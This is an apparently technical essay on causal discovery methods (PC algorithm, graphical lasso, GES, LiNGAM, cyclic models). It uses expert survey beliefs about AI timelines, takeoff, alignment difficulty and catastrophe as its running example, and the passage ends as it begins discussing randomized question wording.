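Every conditional independence test needs assumptions. Shah and Peters proved that if the variable conditioned on is continuous, a test that is valid for every case of conditional independence has no power against any alternative. If the test wrongly rejects independence at most 5% of the time for every conditionally independent population, it also rejects at most 5% of the time when the variables are dependent, however large the sample.

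The proof hides one variable inside another. It starts with a population in which K and D are dependent given A, then writes each person's K into the distant decimal places of their A, so that someone with an A of 62 and a K of 35 gets an A of 62.000035. The answers hardly change, but A now determines K exactly, so K adds nothing to A as a predictor of D. This makes K and D conditionally independent given A. Because the digits can go as far out as necessary, a test that often rejects conditional independence in the original population must also often reject it in the altered one, where rejecting is an error.

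An analyst has to rule out cases where people's opinions about takeoff are hidden in the sixth decimal place of their opinions about alignment. Such cases are unrealistic, but ruling them out takes an assumption, such as that K and D change smoothly with A, and a test is only as trustworthy as the assumption behind it. For beliefs about AI, it is sensible to run both a partial correlation test and the generalised covariance measure. If they disagree, a curved relationship or uneven spread may be responsible.

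The theorem does not apply when the variable conditioned on has only a few possible values, because an analyst can then test within each value and combine the results. The difficulty rating in the expert survey, A, has five options, so the theorem does not cover tests that condition on A alone. These tests are still of limited use, because people who choose the same option may differ in how hard they think alignment is.

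### Gaussian graphical models and the graphical lasso

A Gaussian graphical model shows the partial correlations for all six pairs of the four beliefs in one graph. Each belief is a node, and an edge without an arrowhead joins two nodes if their partial correlation given *all* the other variables is not zero. The chain T → K → A → D would produce three edges, T–K, K–A and A–D. A shared disposition behind all four beliefs would produce all six edges, because no belief fully captures the disposition.

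An analyst could simply run a Fisher z test on each pair. If there were no real edges at all, six tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false edge about 26% of the time. Psychologists often study questionnaires with 20 items, which have 190 possible edges, and there a false edge is almost certain. Many of them therefore use the graphical lasso, which estimates all the edges together and sets the weakest to exactly zero. It looks for the inverse covariance matrix Ω that makes this quantity as large as possible:

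log det(Ω) − trace(SΩ) − λ × (sum of the absolute sizes of the off-diagonal entries of Ω)

S is the sample covariance matrix. The first two terms measure how well Ω fits the data, and the third penalizes edges. A small λ keeps nearly every edge, and a large enough λ removes them all.

To choose λ, software typically fits about 100 graphs with different values and keeps the one with the lowest extended Bayesian information criterion (EBIC):

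EBIC = −2L + E ln(n) + 4γE ln(p)

Here L is the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, E is the number of edges, n the number of respondents and p the number of variables. The researcher sets γ, usually between 0 and 0.5, and higher values favour graphs with fewer edges. With 82 respondents, four beliefs and γ = 0.5, each edge adds a penalty of 7.2 points to the criterion. Ignoring the lasso's shrinkage of the estimates, the last edge added to a graph improves the fit enough to offset that penalty only if its partial correlation in the sample is above about 0.29. In an ordinary test at the 5% level, 0.22 would be significant. If the true partial correlation were 0.17, the sample value would usually fall below both thresholds, and the graph would omit the edge.

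A missing edge therefore does not establish conditional independence. Epskamp and Fried estimated a graph of 20 symptoms of post-traumatic stress from 221 people, and with γ = 0.5 it had 87 edges. When they used only 50 of those people, it had none, because there was too little data to justify any edge. *Guest Editors' Introduction to The Special Issue "Network Psychometrics in Action"* notes that the lasso cannot distinguish evidence that an edge is absent from a lack of evidence that it is present.

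The lasso also favours belief-to-belief inference over a shared disposition as an explanation from the start. According to *Estimating psychopathological networks* (2016), it assumes that the true graph has few edges, and its results cannot validate that assumption. In a simulation where every variable was connected to every other, the lasso returned a graph with many edges missing. A shared disposition implies a fully connected graph like this one. If the lasso reduces it to a few edges between particular beliefs, the result will look like belief-to-belief inference.

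Researchers disagree about how far to trust the edges that remain. Epskamp and Fried consider them likely to be real, since simulations have generally found few false ones. Williams and Rast (2020), in *Back to the basics*, object that statisticians designed the graphical lasso for data with more variables than observations, whereas psychologists usually have many more people than questions. In their simulations with 20 variables and 60% of the possible edges present, the lasso included none of the absent edges in the smallest sample, but more than a fifth of them with 500 people and nearly half with 10,000. Fisher z intervals kept false edges at the chosen rate throughout. The methods performed about equally well when only 20% of the possible edges were present, so how the lasso compares depends on the share of edges present, which is part of what a researcher is trying to discover. A survey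 of four beliefs with a few hundred respondents gives little reason to prefer the lasso to ordinary intervals.

Bayesian methods can provide evidence that an edge is absent. *Bayesian Analysis of the Ordinal Markov Random Field* describes the inclusion Bayes factor, which compares how well the data support graphs with a given edge and graphs without it. A value well above 1 favours the edge, a value well below 1 favours its absence, and a value near 1 means that the data don't clearly favour either. *Statistical Evidence in Psychological Networks* (2026) applied this measure to 293 published networks. The evidence was inconclusive for a third of the edges (a Bayes factor between 1/3 and 3) and strong for fewer than 20% (a factor above 10 or below 1/10).

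The preprint of *Statistical Evidence in Psychological Networks* reports that in networks with more than 70 observations per possible edge, the evidence was strong enough to settle over half of the edges. For the six possible edges among T, K, A and D, this threshold would be 420 people. Surveys with more questions need far larger samples. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence in Nursing and Associated Factors*, used the graphical lasso with γ = 0.5 on 15 questions about AI answered by 1,828 nurses in China. They had only 17 nurses per possible edge. The uncertainty intervals of several smaller edges included zero.

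### Why the graph is not a causal graph without arrows

Adding arrowheads to a Gaussian graphical model does not give a correct causal graph when two variables have a common effect, or collider. The model conditions each pair of variables on all the others, including colliders, and this can create an edge between two variables even if neither causes the other.

Suppose people follow Heninger's recommended procedure for takeoff and alignment, so that K → D ← A. Let K and A each have a correlation of 0.5 with D and be uncorrelated with each other. The partial correlation between K and A given D is (0 − 0.5 × 0.5)/0.75, or −0.33. The graphical model therefore has an edge between K and A, although neither belief influences the other and nothing influences both.

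As in the lawn example, the edge is negative because either belief can explain why D is high. Epskamp and Fried suggest treating an unexpected negative edge as a possible sign of a common effect. The negative edge is also evidence against a single shared disposition that raises all four beliefs, since such a disposition would not make any of the partial correlations negative.

The skeleton of a causal graph is the graph without its arrowheads. Kalisch and Bühlmann state that if the only independences in the population are those the causal graph implies, every edge in the skeleton is also in the Gaussian graphical model, which may have extra edges. The extra edges join variables that are dependent when all the others are held fixed but independent when fewer or none are. In the example, K and A are uncorrelated when nothing is held fixed. Testing that ordinary correlation would be enough to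 remove the false edge, but a Gaussian graphical model doesn't include this test.

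## How does the PC algorithm turn survey answers into a causal graph?

The PC algorithm does include tests of this kind. It examines each pair of beliefs first with nothing held fixed, then with one other belief held fixed, then with two, and it deletes an edge as soon as any test finds independence. The initials come from the first names of two of its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, describe a procedure that comes to this:

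1. Join every pair of variables by an edge without an arrowhead.
2. Test whether each pair is independent with nothing held fixed. If so, delete the edge.
3. Test each remaining pair given one other variable, then given two, and so on. Hold fixed only variables that still share an edge with one of the pair. When a test finds independence, delete the edge and record the variables held fixed, which form the pair's separating set. For a pair deleted in step 2, this set is empty.
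4. Find every trio X—Y—Z in which X and Z have no edge between them. If Y is not in the separating set of X and Z, make Y a collider: X → Y ← Z.
5. Add any further arrows that follow from those already drawn.

Step 3 can ignore distant variables. If two variables have no edge between them in the true graph, holding fixed the direct causes of one of them is enough to separate them (Colombo and Maathuis, 2012, *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning*). Those causes share an edge with that variable, so they are always among the variables that PC tries.

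Step 4 follows from d-separation, because any set that separates X and Z must contain Y if Y is the middle of a chain or fork, and cannot contain Y if Y is a collider.

Step 5 applies three rules named after Christopher Meek:

- If X → Y and Y—Z, and X and Z have no edge, then Y → Z. The opposite arrow would make Y a collider, which step 4 would have found.
- If X → Y → Z and X—Z, then X → Z. The opposite arrow would complete a loop.
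- If X—Y, and X also has undirected edges to V and W, which both have arrows into Y but no edge between them, then X → Y. The opposite arrow would force V and W to point into X to avoid loops, which would create another collider that step 4 would have found.

Meek (2013) proved in *Causal inference and causal explanation with background knowledge* (first published in 1995) that, given a correct set of colliders, these rules add every arrow the colliders imply and no wrong ones. A fourth rule is needed only when an analyst adds outside knowledge, such as the fact that beliefs about AI cannot cause a person's age.

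### A worked run

Suppose that in some population K causes A, and A and T both cause D. The effects are linear. The correlation is 0.5 between K and A, 0.5 between A and D, 0.3 between T and D, and 0.25 between K and D. T is uncorrelated with K and A. Given these exact correlations, PC performs 11 of the 24 possible tests:

| Held fixed | Pair | Correlation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | T, K | 0 | Delete, separating set empty |
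| Nothing | T, A | 0 | Delete, separating set empty |
| Nothing | T, D | 0.30 | Keep |
| Nothing | K, A | 0.50 | Keep |
| Nothing | K, D | 0.25 | Keep |
| Nothing | A, D | 0.50 | Keep |
| D | K, A | 0.45 | Keep |
| A | K, D | 0 | Delete, separating set is A |
| K | A, D | 0.45 | Keep |
| A | T, D | 0.35 | Keep |
| T | A, D | 0.52 | Keep |

The edges K—A, A—D and D—T remain. No belief now has enough neighbours for a test that holds two other beliefs fixed, so the algorithm stops deleting edges.

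Two trios, K—A—D and A—D—T, lack an edge between their ends. The separating set of K and D contains A, so A is not a collider in the first trio. The separating set of A and T is empty. Because it does not contain D, D is a collider, and PC draws A → D ← T. None of Meek's rules applies to the edge between K and A, because no arrow points into either variable. The output is K—A → D ← T.

An undirected edge in the output means that the tests cannot determine its direction. The output therefore represents an equivalence class, which in this case has two members:

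- K → A → D ← T, where views on takeoff influence views on alignment.
- K ← A → D ← T, where views on alignment influence views on takeoff.

*A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (Hasan, Hossain and Gani, 2023) states that graphs belong to the same class if they have the same skeleton and the same colliders whose causes are not adjacent. Reversing K → A changes neither, but reversing A → D would remove the collider at D, and T would then have to correlate with A.

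This is a large reduction, since four variables allow 543 different DAGs. It also rules out reasoning back from D to A, which tests on K, A and D alone could not do. The question about timelines makes this possible, though it isn't about alignment. But the arrow from A to D depends on T being related to D and unrelated to A. If people who expect AI soon also think alignment is hard, as many probably do, PC keeps the edge between T and A and loses this evidence about direction.

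In some populations PC can orient every edge, because the equivalence class contains only one graph. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* gives an example that, applied to our beliefs, would have K and T both cause A, and A cause D. Because K and T are independent, PC makes A a collider, K → A ← T. It then uses the first of Meek's rules to orient A → D, since the opposite arrow would make A a collider between K and D as well.

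### What the assumptions mean for beliefs

PC is guaranteed to find the right equivalence class only if several assumptions hold. Spirtes and colleagues admit that data often fail to meet them, but say that most causal models in the social sciences need assumptions just as strong.

Under the **causal Markov condition**, a variable is independent of everything it does not affect once we hold its direct causes fixed. For beliefs, this means that every association between answers must have a causal explanation. Pooling different communities in one survey can create an association that seems to violate the condition. Suppose that half the members of one community have a high K and half have a high D, while in a second community of the same size both shares are 10%. K and D are unrelated within each community. In the pooled sample, 30% of people have a high D, but 43% of those with a high K do.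 The statistician Udny Yule used these numbers in 1903 to show how mixing records of men and women could make a trait seem inherited when it was not. Spirtes and colleagues treat group membership in such a case as an unmeasured common cause, so the condition still holds.

**Faithfulness** requires every independence in the population to come from the structure of the graph, not from effects that happen to cancel. Suppose that expecting a fast takeoff (K) makes people think alignment is harder (A), which raises their D, but also makes them expect governments to become alarmed and act, which lowers D by the same amount. K and D are then uncorrelated even though K affects D in two ways. PC would delete the edge between them in the first round, with an empty separating set, and conclude that K → A ← D, reversing the true arrow from A to D. Spirtes and colleagues prove that exact cancellation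 in linear models has probability zero unless something tunes the effects to match, but near-cancellation can also mislead tests on a small sample.

PC assumes **no hidden common causes**, meaning that the survey measured every common cause of any two measured beliefs. This rules out an unmeasured disposition that shapes several beliefs, so PC cannot test whether such a disposition explains the associations between beliefs better than people inferring one belief from another.

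The questionnaire study *Responses to Stress* gives an example of the exclusion. Gender correlated at 0.37 with avoiding touch from people of the same sex, but at only 0.05 with avoiding touch from the opposite sex. The two kinds of avoidance correlated at 0.61. Holding same-sex avoidance fixed raised the correlation between gender and opposite-sex avoidance to 0.25. PC would therefore make same-sex avoidance a collider, with an arrow into it from opposite-sex avoidance. But a general discomfort with touch that affects both kinds of avoidance would produce the same pattern, and seems at least as plausible. The FCI algorithm allows for such hidden causes, but produces a less definite graph.

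**The algorithm assumes there are no causal loops.** If believing that alignment is hard makes someone expect catastrophe, expecting catastrophe must not also make alignment seem harder. People who revise their beliefs until they fit together probably violate this assumption.

Spirtes and colleagues also require the causal relations among the variables to be the same for every member of the population. If some respondents reason from A to D and others from D to A, the population does not meet this requirement, and no single DAG describes it.

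The PC algorithm assumes that its conditional independence tests give correct results. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) calls this arguably the most fragile assumption in practice. A larger sample or a better choice of test makes it more credible. For beliefs about AI, the assumption that there are no hidden common causes looks at least as doubtful, and a larger sample won't make that one more credible.

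### When every belief stays correlated

Now suppose that all six pairs of beliefs correlate at 0.5. The partial correlation between any two is 0.33 given a third belief and 0.25 given both of the others. PC performs all 24 tests, finds dependence each time and deletes no edges. A collider requires two beliefs with no edge between them, so step 4 finds none. Meek's rules can only add arrows when the graph already has some, so they add none either. The output is a complete graph without arrows.

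This is the likely result whenever opinions are all strongly correlated and the sample is large. The equivalence class then contains 24 graphs, one for each possible order of the four beliefs, with every belief directly affecting all those after it. A single shared disposition would produce exactly these correlations, but its graph is not among the 24 because PC considers only graphs without hidden common causes.

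Spirtes and colleagues ran PC on data from a study in which 3,398 schoolboys said, in two interviews, whether they belonged to the "leading crowd" and whether they had a favourable attitude towards it. PC returned a nearly complete graph, even though the researchers had specified which answers came first. They suggested that the boys might be a mixture of groups with different causal structures. A complete graph is therefore a reason to look for hidden causes and mixed groups, but it doesn't show which of these is present.

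In small samples, the more serious danger is an output that looks informative. With about 82 respondents, the number who probably answered all four questions in the 2023 expert survey, a test at the 5% level misses a partial correlation of 0.33 about 14% of the time. Suppose it misses only the one between T and K given A:

1. PC deletes T—K and records A as the separating set.
2. In the trio T—D—K, the separating set does not contain D, so D becomes a collider: T → D ← K.
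3. A has undirected edges to T and K, which both point into D and have no edge between them. Meek's third rule therefore gives A → D.

One missed correlation turned a graph without arrows into one where timelines, takeoff and alignment difficulty all cause p(doom). An analyst who already believed that people reason from premises to a conclusion would probably accept this graph. If the test had instead missed the correlation between T and K given D, the same steps would have made all the arrows point into A.

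### How the significance threshold changes the graph

PC treats a non-significant result as independence and deletes the edge, whereas most research would leave the question open. The significance level therefore determines how many edges remain, and Colombo and Maathuis describe it as a tuning parameter, with smaller values tending to give fewer edges. It is no longer the probability of a false result, because the algorithm runs many tests and the results of earlier tests determine which ones it runs later.

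The population from the first worked run shows how much this choice matters. With 82 respondents, the first round of tests would go wrong this often:

| Significance level | K—D deleted too early | T—D wrongly deleted | T—K wrongly kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 62% | 43% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 38% | 21% | 5% |
| 0.20 | 16% | 7% | 20% |

Deleting T—D removes the collider, so the edge from A to D loses its arrowhead. PC should delete K—D in the next round, with A in the separating set. Deleting it too early leaves the separating set empty, so PC marks A as a collider, K → A ← D. If PC also finds the true collider, A → D ← T, the edge between A and D has an arrowhead at each end.

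For samples this small, the usual 0.05 level is probably too strict. Spirtes and colleagues suggest that a level of 0.2 may work better below 100 respondents and 0.1 between 100 and 300, and that the level should fall as the sample grows. A higher level leaves more false edges after the first round, though later tests can still delete them.

The same sensitivity appears in a survey that Spirtes and colleagues analysed, which recorded respondents' race, sex, age and opinion on legal abortion. A variant called PC*, which tests two variables by holding fixed only variables on a path between them, drew an arrow from race to opinion at the 5% significance level but not at the 1% level. Ordinary PC omitted the arrow even at 5%, because it also tested race and opinion with age held fixed and found them independent. A reader who saw only one of these graphs would not know that the link between race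 and opinion depended on the significance level and the version of PC. In *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents*, Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026) argue that users should set thresholds visibly, rather than have an AI assistant adjust them unseen. An analysis of beliefs about AI should therefore report the graph at several significance levels.

Arrows are generally less reliable than edges. In simulations with ten variables, each linked to about two others, Spirtes and colleagues found that two versions of PC added false arrowheads at a rate of about 20%, even with 1,000 or more observations. False edges were rare at every sample size. When the true graph had many edges, missing edges were common, and in small samples all the algorithms tended to omit more than half of the true edges.

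### How the order of the variables changes the graph

With a sample, PC's output can depend on whether the data file lists T or D first, though with perfect information the order makes no difference. When PC found arrowheads at both ends of A—D, the software that Colombo and Maathuis used kept only the arrow it drew last. The output was therefore either K → A → D ← T or K → A ← D ← T, depending on which trio the column order put last. In the first graph, thinking that alignment is hard makes people expect catastrophe, and in the second the effect runs the other way.

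The order can also change which edges remain. Suppose that K and T cause A, and K and A cause D. T and D are independent given K and A, so PC should delete the T-D edge. Suppose also that A and D wrongly appear independent in the sample given K and T. If PC tests A and D first, it deletes the A-D edge. A is then no longer a neighbour of D, so PC never tests T and D given both K and A, and the T-D edge stays. If PC tests T and D first, it deletes both edges.

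Colombo and Maathuis ran PC with 25 random orders of the variables on a yeast dataset with 5,361 genes measured in only 63 organisms. Each skeleton had roughly 5,000 edges, of which about 1,500 appeared in every run and about 2,000 in no more than half of the runs. Four beliefs leave much less room for such variation, and Colombo and Maathuis consider it a minor issue when there are few variables, but avoiding it takes no extra effort.

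Their remedy, PC-stable, updates the lists of neighbours only after finishing all the tests with a given number of variables held fixed. In the last example, it deletes both A—D and T—D regardless of the order. The skeleton is still wrong, because A—D should have stayed, but it no longer depends on the order. Averin and colleagues found PC-stable in most of the widely used packages for R and Python. Several packages can also log each test, so an analyst can find the test responsible for an arrow.

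PC-stable alone does not resolve conflicts between colliders, but a conservative version of PC can. It rechecks every trio whose ends lack an edge, finds all the sets of neighbours that separate the ends, and draws a collider only if the middle variable is in none of them. In the sample where PC deleted K—D too early, K and D appear independent both with nothing held fixed and given A. Since A is in some of the separating sets but not others, the conservative version draws no collider at A. The collider at D is unaffected, and the output is the correct K—A → D ← T.

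Colombo and Maathuis found that the conservative version often leaves very few arrows, and proposed a majority rule instead, which makes the middle variable a collider if it is in fewer than half of the separating sets. They also suggest marking any remaining conflict with a double-headed arrow, which in their output means only that the results were contradictory. In other graphs, the same symbol represents a hidden common cause.

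### Bootstrapping

The graph from one sample does not show how easily a slightly different sample would have changed it. Bootstrapping estimates this from the data at hand:

1. Draw respondents at random from the survey, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some people will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Run the algorithm on the new sample.
3. Repeat this at least 100 times, and count how often each edge and each arrow appears.

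*Data Analysis with Bayesian Networks* (Friedman, Goldszmidt and Wyner, 2013) tested the method on data generated from known graphs with 37 to 100 variables, using samples of 100 to 1,000 and a score-based search instead of PC. Features that appeared in a large share of the new samples were rarely false, even when data were scarce. Most errors were missed features. So finding K—A in 95% of the new samples is fairly good evidence for the edge, but finding it in only 40% is poor evidence against it.

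No fixed percentage separates real edges from false ones, because the right cut-off depends on the data (*Structure Variability in Bayesian Networks*, 2009). Bootstrapping is also not fully independent of the analyst's other choices. Banerjee, Andrews and Kummerfeld (2025) proved in *An extensive simulation study evaluating the interaction of resampling techniques* that some ways of resampling have nearly the same effect as particular settings of the algorithm's tuning parameters.

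A high percentage also doesn't support the assumptions. If a shared disposition causes all four beliefs and the sample is large, nearly every new sample will produce the same six edges, even though no belief influences any other.

### Searching by score

Score-based methods reach the same equivalence classes without separate tests. They give each graph a score for how well it fits the data, with a penalty for each edge, and search for the best one. The two common scores are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For linear models of normally distributed variables, graphs with the lowest values of these are best:

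AIC = −2L + 2E

BIC = −2L + E ln(n)

With 82 respondents, BIC keeps an extra edge if a test of that edge would be significant at about the 0.036 level. With 1,668 respondents, the level falls to about 0.006. For AIC, it is about 0.16 in both cases. BIC's level thus falls as the sample grows, which is what Spirtes and colleagues recommend for the significance level in PC.

*Finding Optimal Bayesian Networks* (2013) describes greedy equivalence search (GES), which moves from one equivalence class to another in two phases. The search starts with no edges and keeps adding the edge that improves the score most, until no addition helps. It then removes edges for as long as that improves the score. *Extremely Greedy Equivalence Search* (2025) restates the guarantee that, with a suitable score and enough data, the search reaches the true class even though it considers only one change at a time. According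 to *Less Greedy Equivalence Search* (2025), BIC is suitable for linear models of normal data, provided that the population is faithful to some DAG.

In the first worked population, GES would add K—A, A—D and T—D, then stop. It also finds the collider at D, but by comparing how well different graphs fit the data. If D were not a collider, the correlations of 0.5 between A and D and 0.3 between D and T would imply a correlation of 0.15 between A and T. The actual correlation is zero, so the collider fits better. With 82 respondents, however, the data would typically be only about four times as probable with the collider as without it, which is weak evidence for an arrow. With 242 respondents, they would be nearly 60 times as probable.

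Tabu search usually works on individual graphs. At each step it adds, deletes or reverses one arrow, and it keeps a list of recent graphs that it may not revisit. This lets it accept a worse score temporarily to escape a graph that no single change can improve. Its output has an arrow on every edge, which can be misleading because AIC and BIC give every graph in an equivalence class the same score. On the tightly packaged opinions, tabu search with enough data would return one of the 24 complete graphs, and the answers would provide no reason to prefer its arrows to those of the other 23. Friedman and colleagues avoided this problem by converting each graph to its equivalence class before counting arrows.

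## Can one-time answers show which belief influences which?

PC and GES need colliders to draw arrows, and beliefs that all correlate with each other provide none. Other methods can orient an edge such as A—D, but each needs a further assumption about how beliefs depend on one another. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) shows why. We can reproduce any table of how many respondents chose each combination of A and D by drawing each person's A first, then drawing D with the frequencies found among people with that A. We can reproduce it equally well by drawing D first and then A. The first model has an arrow from A to D and the second has one from D to A, so we can't use the table to choose between them unless we rule out some kinds of dependence in advance.

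### Putting some variables first

The easiest assumption to justify is a background ordering. Opinions about AI cannot change a person's age or where they went to university, so an analyst can forbid arrows from beliefs to these variables before running PC. Forbidding these arrows can also orient edges between beliefs. Grace and colleagues found that respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. Suppose region of study was related to D, but not among people with the same T. PC alone would return region—T—D without arrows. Since T cannot point into region, the first edge becomes region → T, and Meek's first rule then gives T → D.

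Real data are unlikely to be this simple. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median probability of human extinction of 10%, compared with 5% among those from Europe and North America. Earlier timelines might explain the gap, but so might differences in news coverage, culture or how people use probabilities. If region affects D by any of these other routes, region and D remain dependent given T, and PC cannot orient T—D.

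No such ordering is available among T, K, A and D. The events have an order, since AGI has to arrive before it can take off, but people can form the beliefs in any order. Someone may hear that AI could kill everyone and only later think about when AGI will arrive. An analyst who imposed the order T, K, A, D would get arrows from the premises to p(doom) even if every respondent had started with p(doom) and reasoned back to the premises.

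Some variables that look like background may themselves depend on people's beliefs. People who had thought a lot about the issue gave a median extinction probability of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. Thinking may have raised their estimates, but Grace and colleagues point out that people may think a lot about AI because they are concerned. Forbidding an arrow from D to the amount of thought would rule out this second explanation without evidence.

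### LiNGAM

The linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, or LiNGAM, infers the direction of influence between beliefs from the shape of the noise distribution. The noise in a belief is everything that affects it apart from the other beliefs in the graph. According to *AdaPS-LiNGAM* (2026), the model assumes linear effects, no causal loops, and noise terms that are independent of each other, continuous and not normally distributed.

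Suppose K is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, and A equals K plus noise that is also equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1.

1. Predict A from K, the true direction. The best line is A = K, so the residual is just the noise. It ranges from −1 to 1 whatever a person's K.
2. Predict K from A, the wrong direction. The best line is K = A/2. Among people with an A of 0, the residual ranges from −1 to 1. Among people with an A of 1, it ranges only from −0.5 to 0.5. An A of 2 is possible only if K and the noise are both 1, so the residual is exactly 0.

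Least squares guarantees that the residual is uncorrelated with the predictor in both directions, so correlation can't show which direction is right. But in the wrong direction, A predicts how large the residual can be, so LiNGAM has to test for full independence.

The method fails if K and the noise are both normal, because the residual is then independent of the predictor in both directions. Ni derives this from the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. Under this theorem, two weighted sums of the same independent quantities can be independent of each other only if every quantity that appears in both is normal. In the wrong direction, A and the residual are both weighted sums of K and the noise.

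*A direct method for estimating a causal ordering* (2014) extends the comparison to many variables. The method uses each belief in turn to predict all the others, and puts first the belief that is independent of all the resulting residuals. It then replaces the other beliefs with their residuals and repeats the search. When all four beliefs correlate, PC leaves 24 possible orders, but LiNGAM returns one.

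Inferring direction this way requires assumptions that beliefs about AI may well violate. If a shared disposition affects both K and A, it affects both the predictor and the residual in either direction, so neither direction passes the test. Failure in both directions would be a useful warning, but a program that only picks the better of the two will draw an arrow anyway. Measurement error causes similar problems. Even when the assumptions hold, nearly normal noise provides little information about direction in a small sample, and *GaussDetect-LiNGAM* (2025) notes that non-normal noise is often hard to detect in practice.

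### When the answer scale produces the arrow

Survey answers about AI are far from normally distributed, but much of their shape comes from the questionnaire. Their non-normality therefore does not necessarily make them ideal for LiNGAM.

Suppose people's worries about alignment and catastrophe are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5. LiNGAM cannot find a direction between them. Now suppose respondents report their worry about catastrophe as a percentage. A respondent with average worry answers 5%, and each additional standard deviation of worry multiplies the answer by about 2.7. The median answer is then 5% and the mean about 8%, close to the 5% and 9% in the 2023 expert survey.

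If we predict this D from A, the standard deviation of D is 4.7 percentage points among people whose A is one standard deviation below average, and 12.7 among those whose A is one standard deviation above. The residual clearly depends on A, which counts against A → D. If we predict A from D, the spread of A is the same at every value of D, and the only flaw is that the relationship is curved. Comparing the two directions would favour D → A even if everyone had reasoned from A to D, because D is the answer people gave as a percentage.

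Taking the logarithm of D would remove the false arrow in this example, but an answer of 0% has no logarithm. Ranking the answers, which helps with extreme timelines, gives every variable a flat distribution regardless of what people believe. Rounding adds spikes at popular numbers. When Grace and colleagues asked how much AI progress would have been lost with fewer resources, they got many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected and suspected that some people had misunderstood. Spikes like these make a distribution non-normal but contain no information about which belief came first.

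A has only five possible answers in that survey, so it isn't continuous either. Ni stresses that discrete answers are non-Gaussian, but that this doesn't make them suitable for LiNGAM, which requires a sum of independent noises. Other methods, designed for ordered options such as "easier" and "harder", restrict how the probability of each option can depend on another variable, so the causal direction they infer is only as credible as that restriction.

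Another method assumes that the noise in every variable has the same variance. In a linear model, a variable with no causes in the graph then has the smallest variance, so the method can place it first in the causal order. But a variable's variance depends on its units, so equal variances have no clear meaning when T is in years and D is in percentage points.

### Beliefs that influence each other

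LiNGAM and the standard reading of PC's output both assume that influence runs one way, which is doubtful for people who try to keep their beliefs consistent. Suppose each unit of A adds 0.5 to D, and each unit of D adds 0.5 to A. If reading a paper raises someone's A by 1, their D rises by 0.5, which raises A by another 0.25, and so on, until A has risen by 1.33 in total and D by 0.67. A one-time survey records only the final levels of A and D.

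If people's other reasons for A and D are independent and vary equally, the correlation between the two beliefs across people is 0.8. Predicting D from A also gives a slope of 0.8, although setting a person's A one unit higher and holding it there would raise D by only 0.5. A one-way effect in either direction or a shared disposition could produce the same correlation. *backShift* (2015) states that no one can learn the structure of such a linear system from observational data without further assumptions.

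Conditional independence tests can still be useful. *Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles* (Mooij and Claassen, 2020) proves that the output of FCI, a version of PC that allows for hidden causes, remains correct for a broad class of systems with feedback, and extends the result to PC. With enough data, FCI can show that some variables affect others and that particular loops are absent, but the guarantee does not cover showing that a loop is present.

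Suppose that K directly affects only A, T directly affects only D, and A and D affect each other (K → A ⇄ D ← T). The only independence is between K and T. PC deletes the edge between them, finds colliders at A and D, and draws arrows from K and T into both, leaving the edge between A and D undirected. The arrows from K to D and from T to A correctly show influence, but K affects D only through A, and T affects A only through D. A graph without loops, in which K and T each directly affect both A and D, and A affects D, implies the same single independence. The tests therefore cannot distinguish one-way influence between A and D from mutual influence.

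Non-normal noise can narrow the possibilities further. In the example with two effects of 0.5, an extension of LiNGAM would find two solutions, one where both effects are 0.5 and one where both are 2. With effects of 2, each adjustment would be bigger than the last and the beliefs would never settle, so an analyst who assumes that they do settle can discard that solution. Ni explains that this works when no two loops share a variable. If D is in one loop with A and another with K, the analyst needs more information. The problems with percentages and rounding also remain.

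All these methods need respondents whose beliefs have stopped adjusting. Ryan and Dablander (2025), in *Equilibrium Causal Models*, argue that one-time data can reveal long-term effects within a person, even with causal loops, if the measurements capture the system's resting state. Beliefs about AI were probably still changing in October 2023. The combined forecast for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 expert surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Some respondents may have revised their timelines without yet working out what this meant for D.

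### Differences between people and changes within one person

"People with a higher T have a higher D" compares different people. "If this person's T rose, their D would rise" is a claim about change within one person, and it can be false when the comparison between people is true. Suppose that three respondents answer the same two questions a year apart:

| Respondent | First survey: years until AGI | First survey: D | Second survey: years until AGI | Second survey: D |
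|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 60% | 8 | 55% |
| 2 | 22 | 35% | 18 | 30% |
| 3 | 32 | 10% | 28 | 5% |

In each survey, respondents who expect AGI ten years sooner have a D 25 points higher, and the correlation between T and D is +1. But between the surveys, every respondent's T rose and their D fell. Perhaps the three people have lasting differences in outlook, while the year's progress brought AGI nearer and also produced systems that seemed easier to control. Someone with only one survey might wrongly conclude from the correlation that persuading people of short timelines would raise their D.

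The expert surveys give weak evidence of this pattern. The forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, while the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, though the median stayed at 5%. The 2023 round included many new respondents, so these figures do not show that individuals changed their answers in this way.

Political beliefs provide better evidence. In *Between-Person Methods Provide Limited Insight About Within-Person Belief Systems*, Brandt and Morgan (2022) analysed repeated surveys from the Netherlands and the United States lasting six months to ten years. Most of the variation came from stable differences between people. Correlations between beliefs were larger between people than within a person over time, and some had opposite signs at the two levels. Correlations from a single survey most resembled the between-person ones. Grossmann's interview with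 Brandt, *How we connect our political beliefs*, gives the example that supporters of abortion rights tend to oppose the death penalty, but this does not mean that changing one view would change the other.

If beliefs about AI are similar, a correlation in a one-time survey mostly reflects whatever makes some people consistently more worried than others. That could be a disposition, but it could also be inferences people made years ago and have not revisited. Repeated answers would help distinguish these explanations but would not be enough on their own, since a news event can change two beliefs at once without either affecting the other.

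### Using random question wording

Random assignment can help show which belief influences which, even in a one-time survey. Respondents to the expert survey were randomly given one of two wordings of the timelines question, and the typical timelines in the two groups were 17 and 34 years. If the wording changed T, we can check whether it also changed D.

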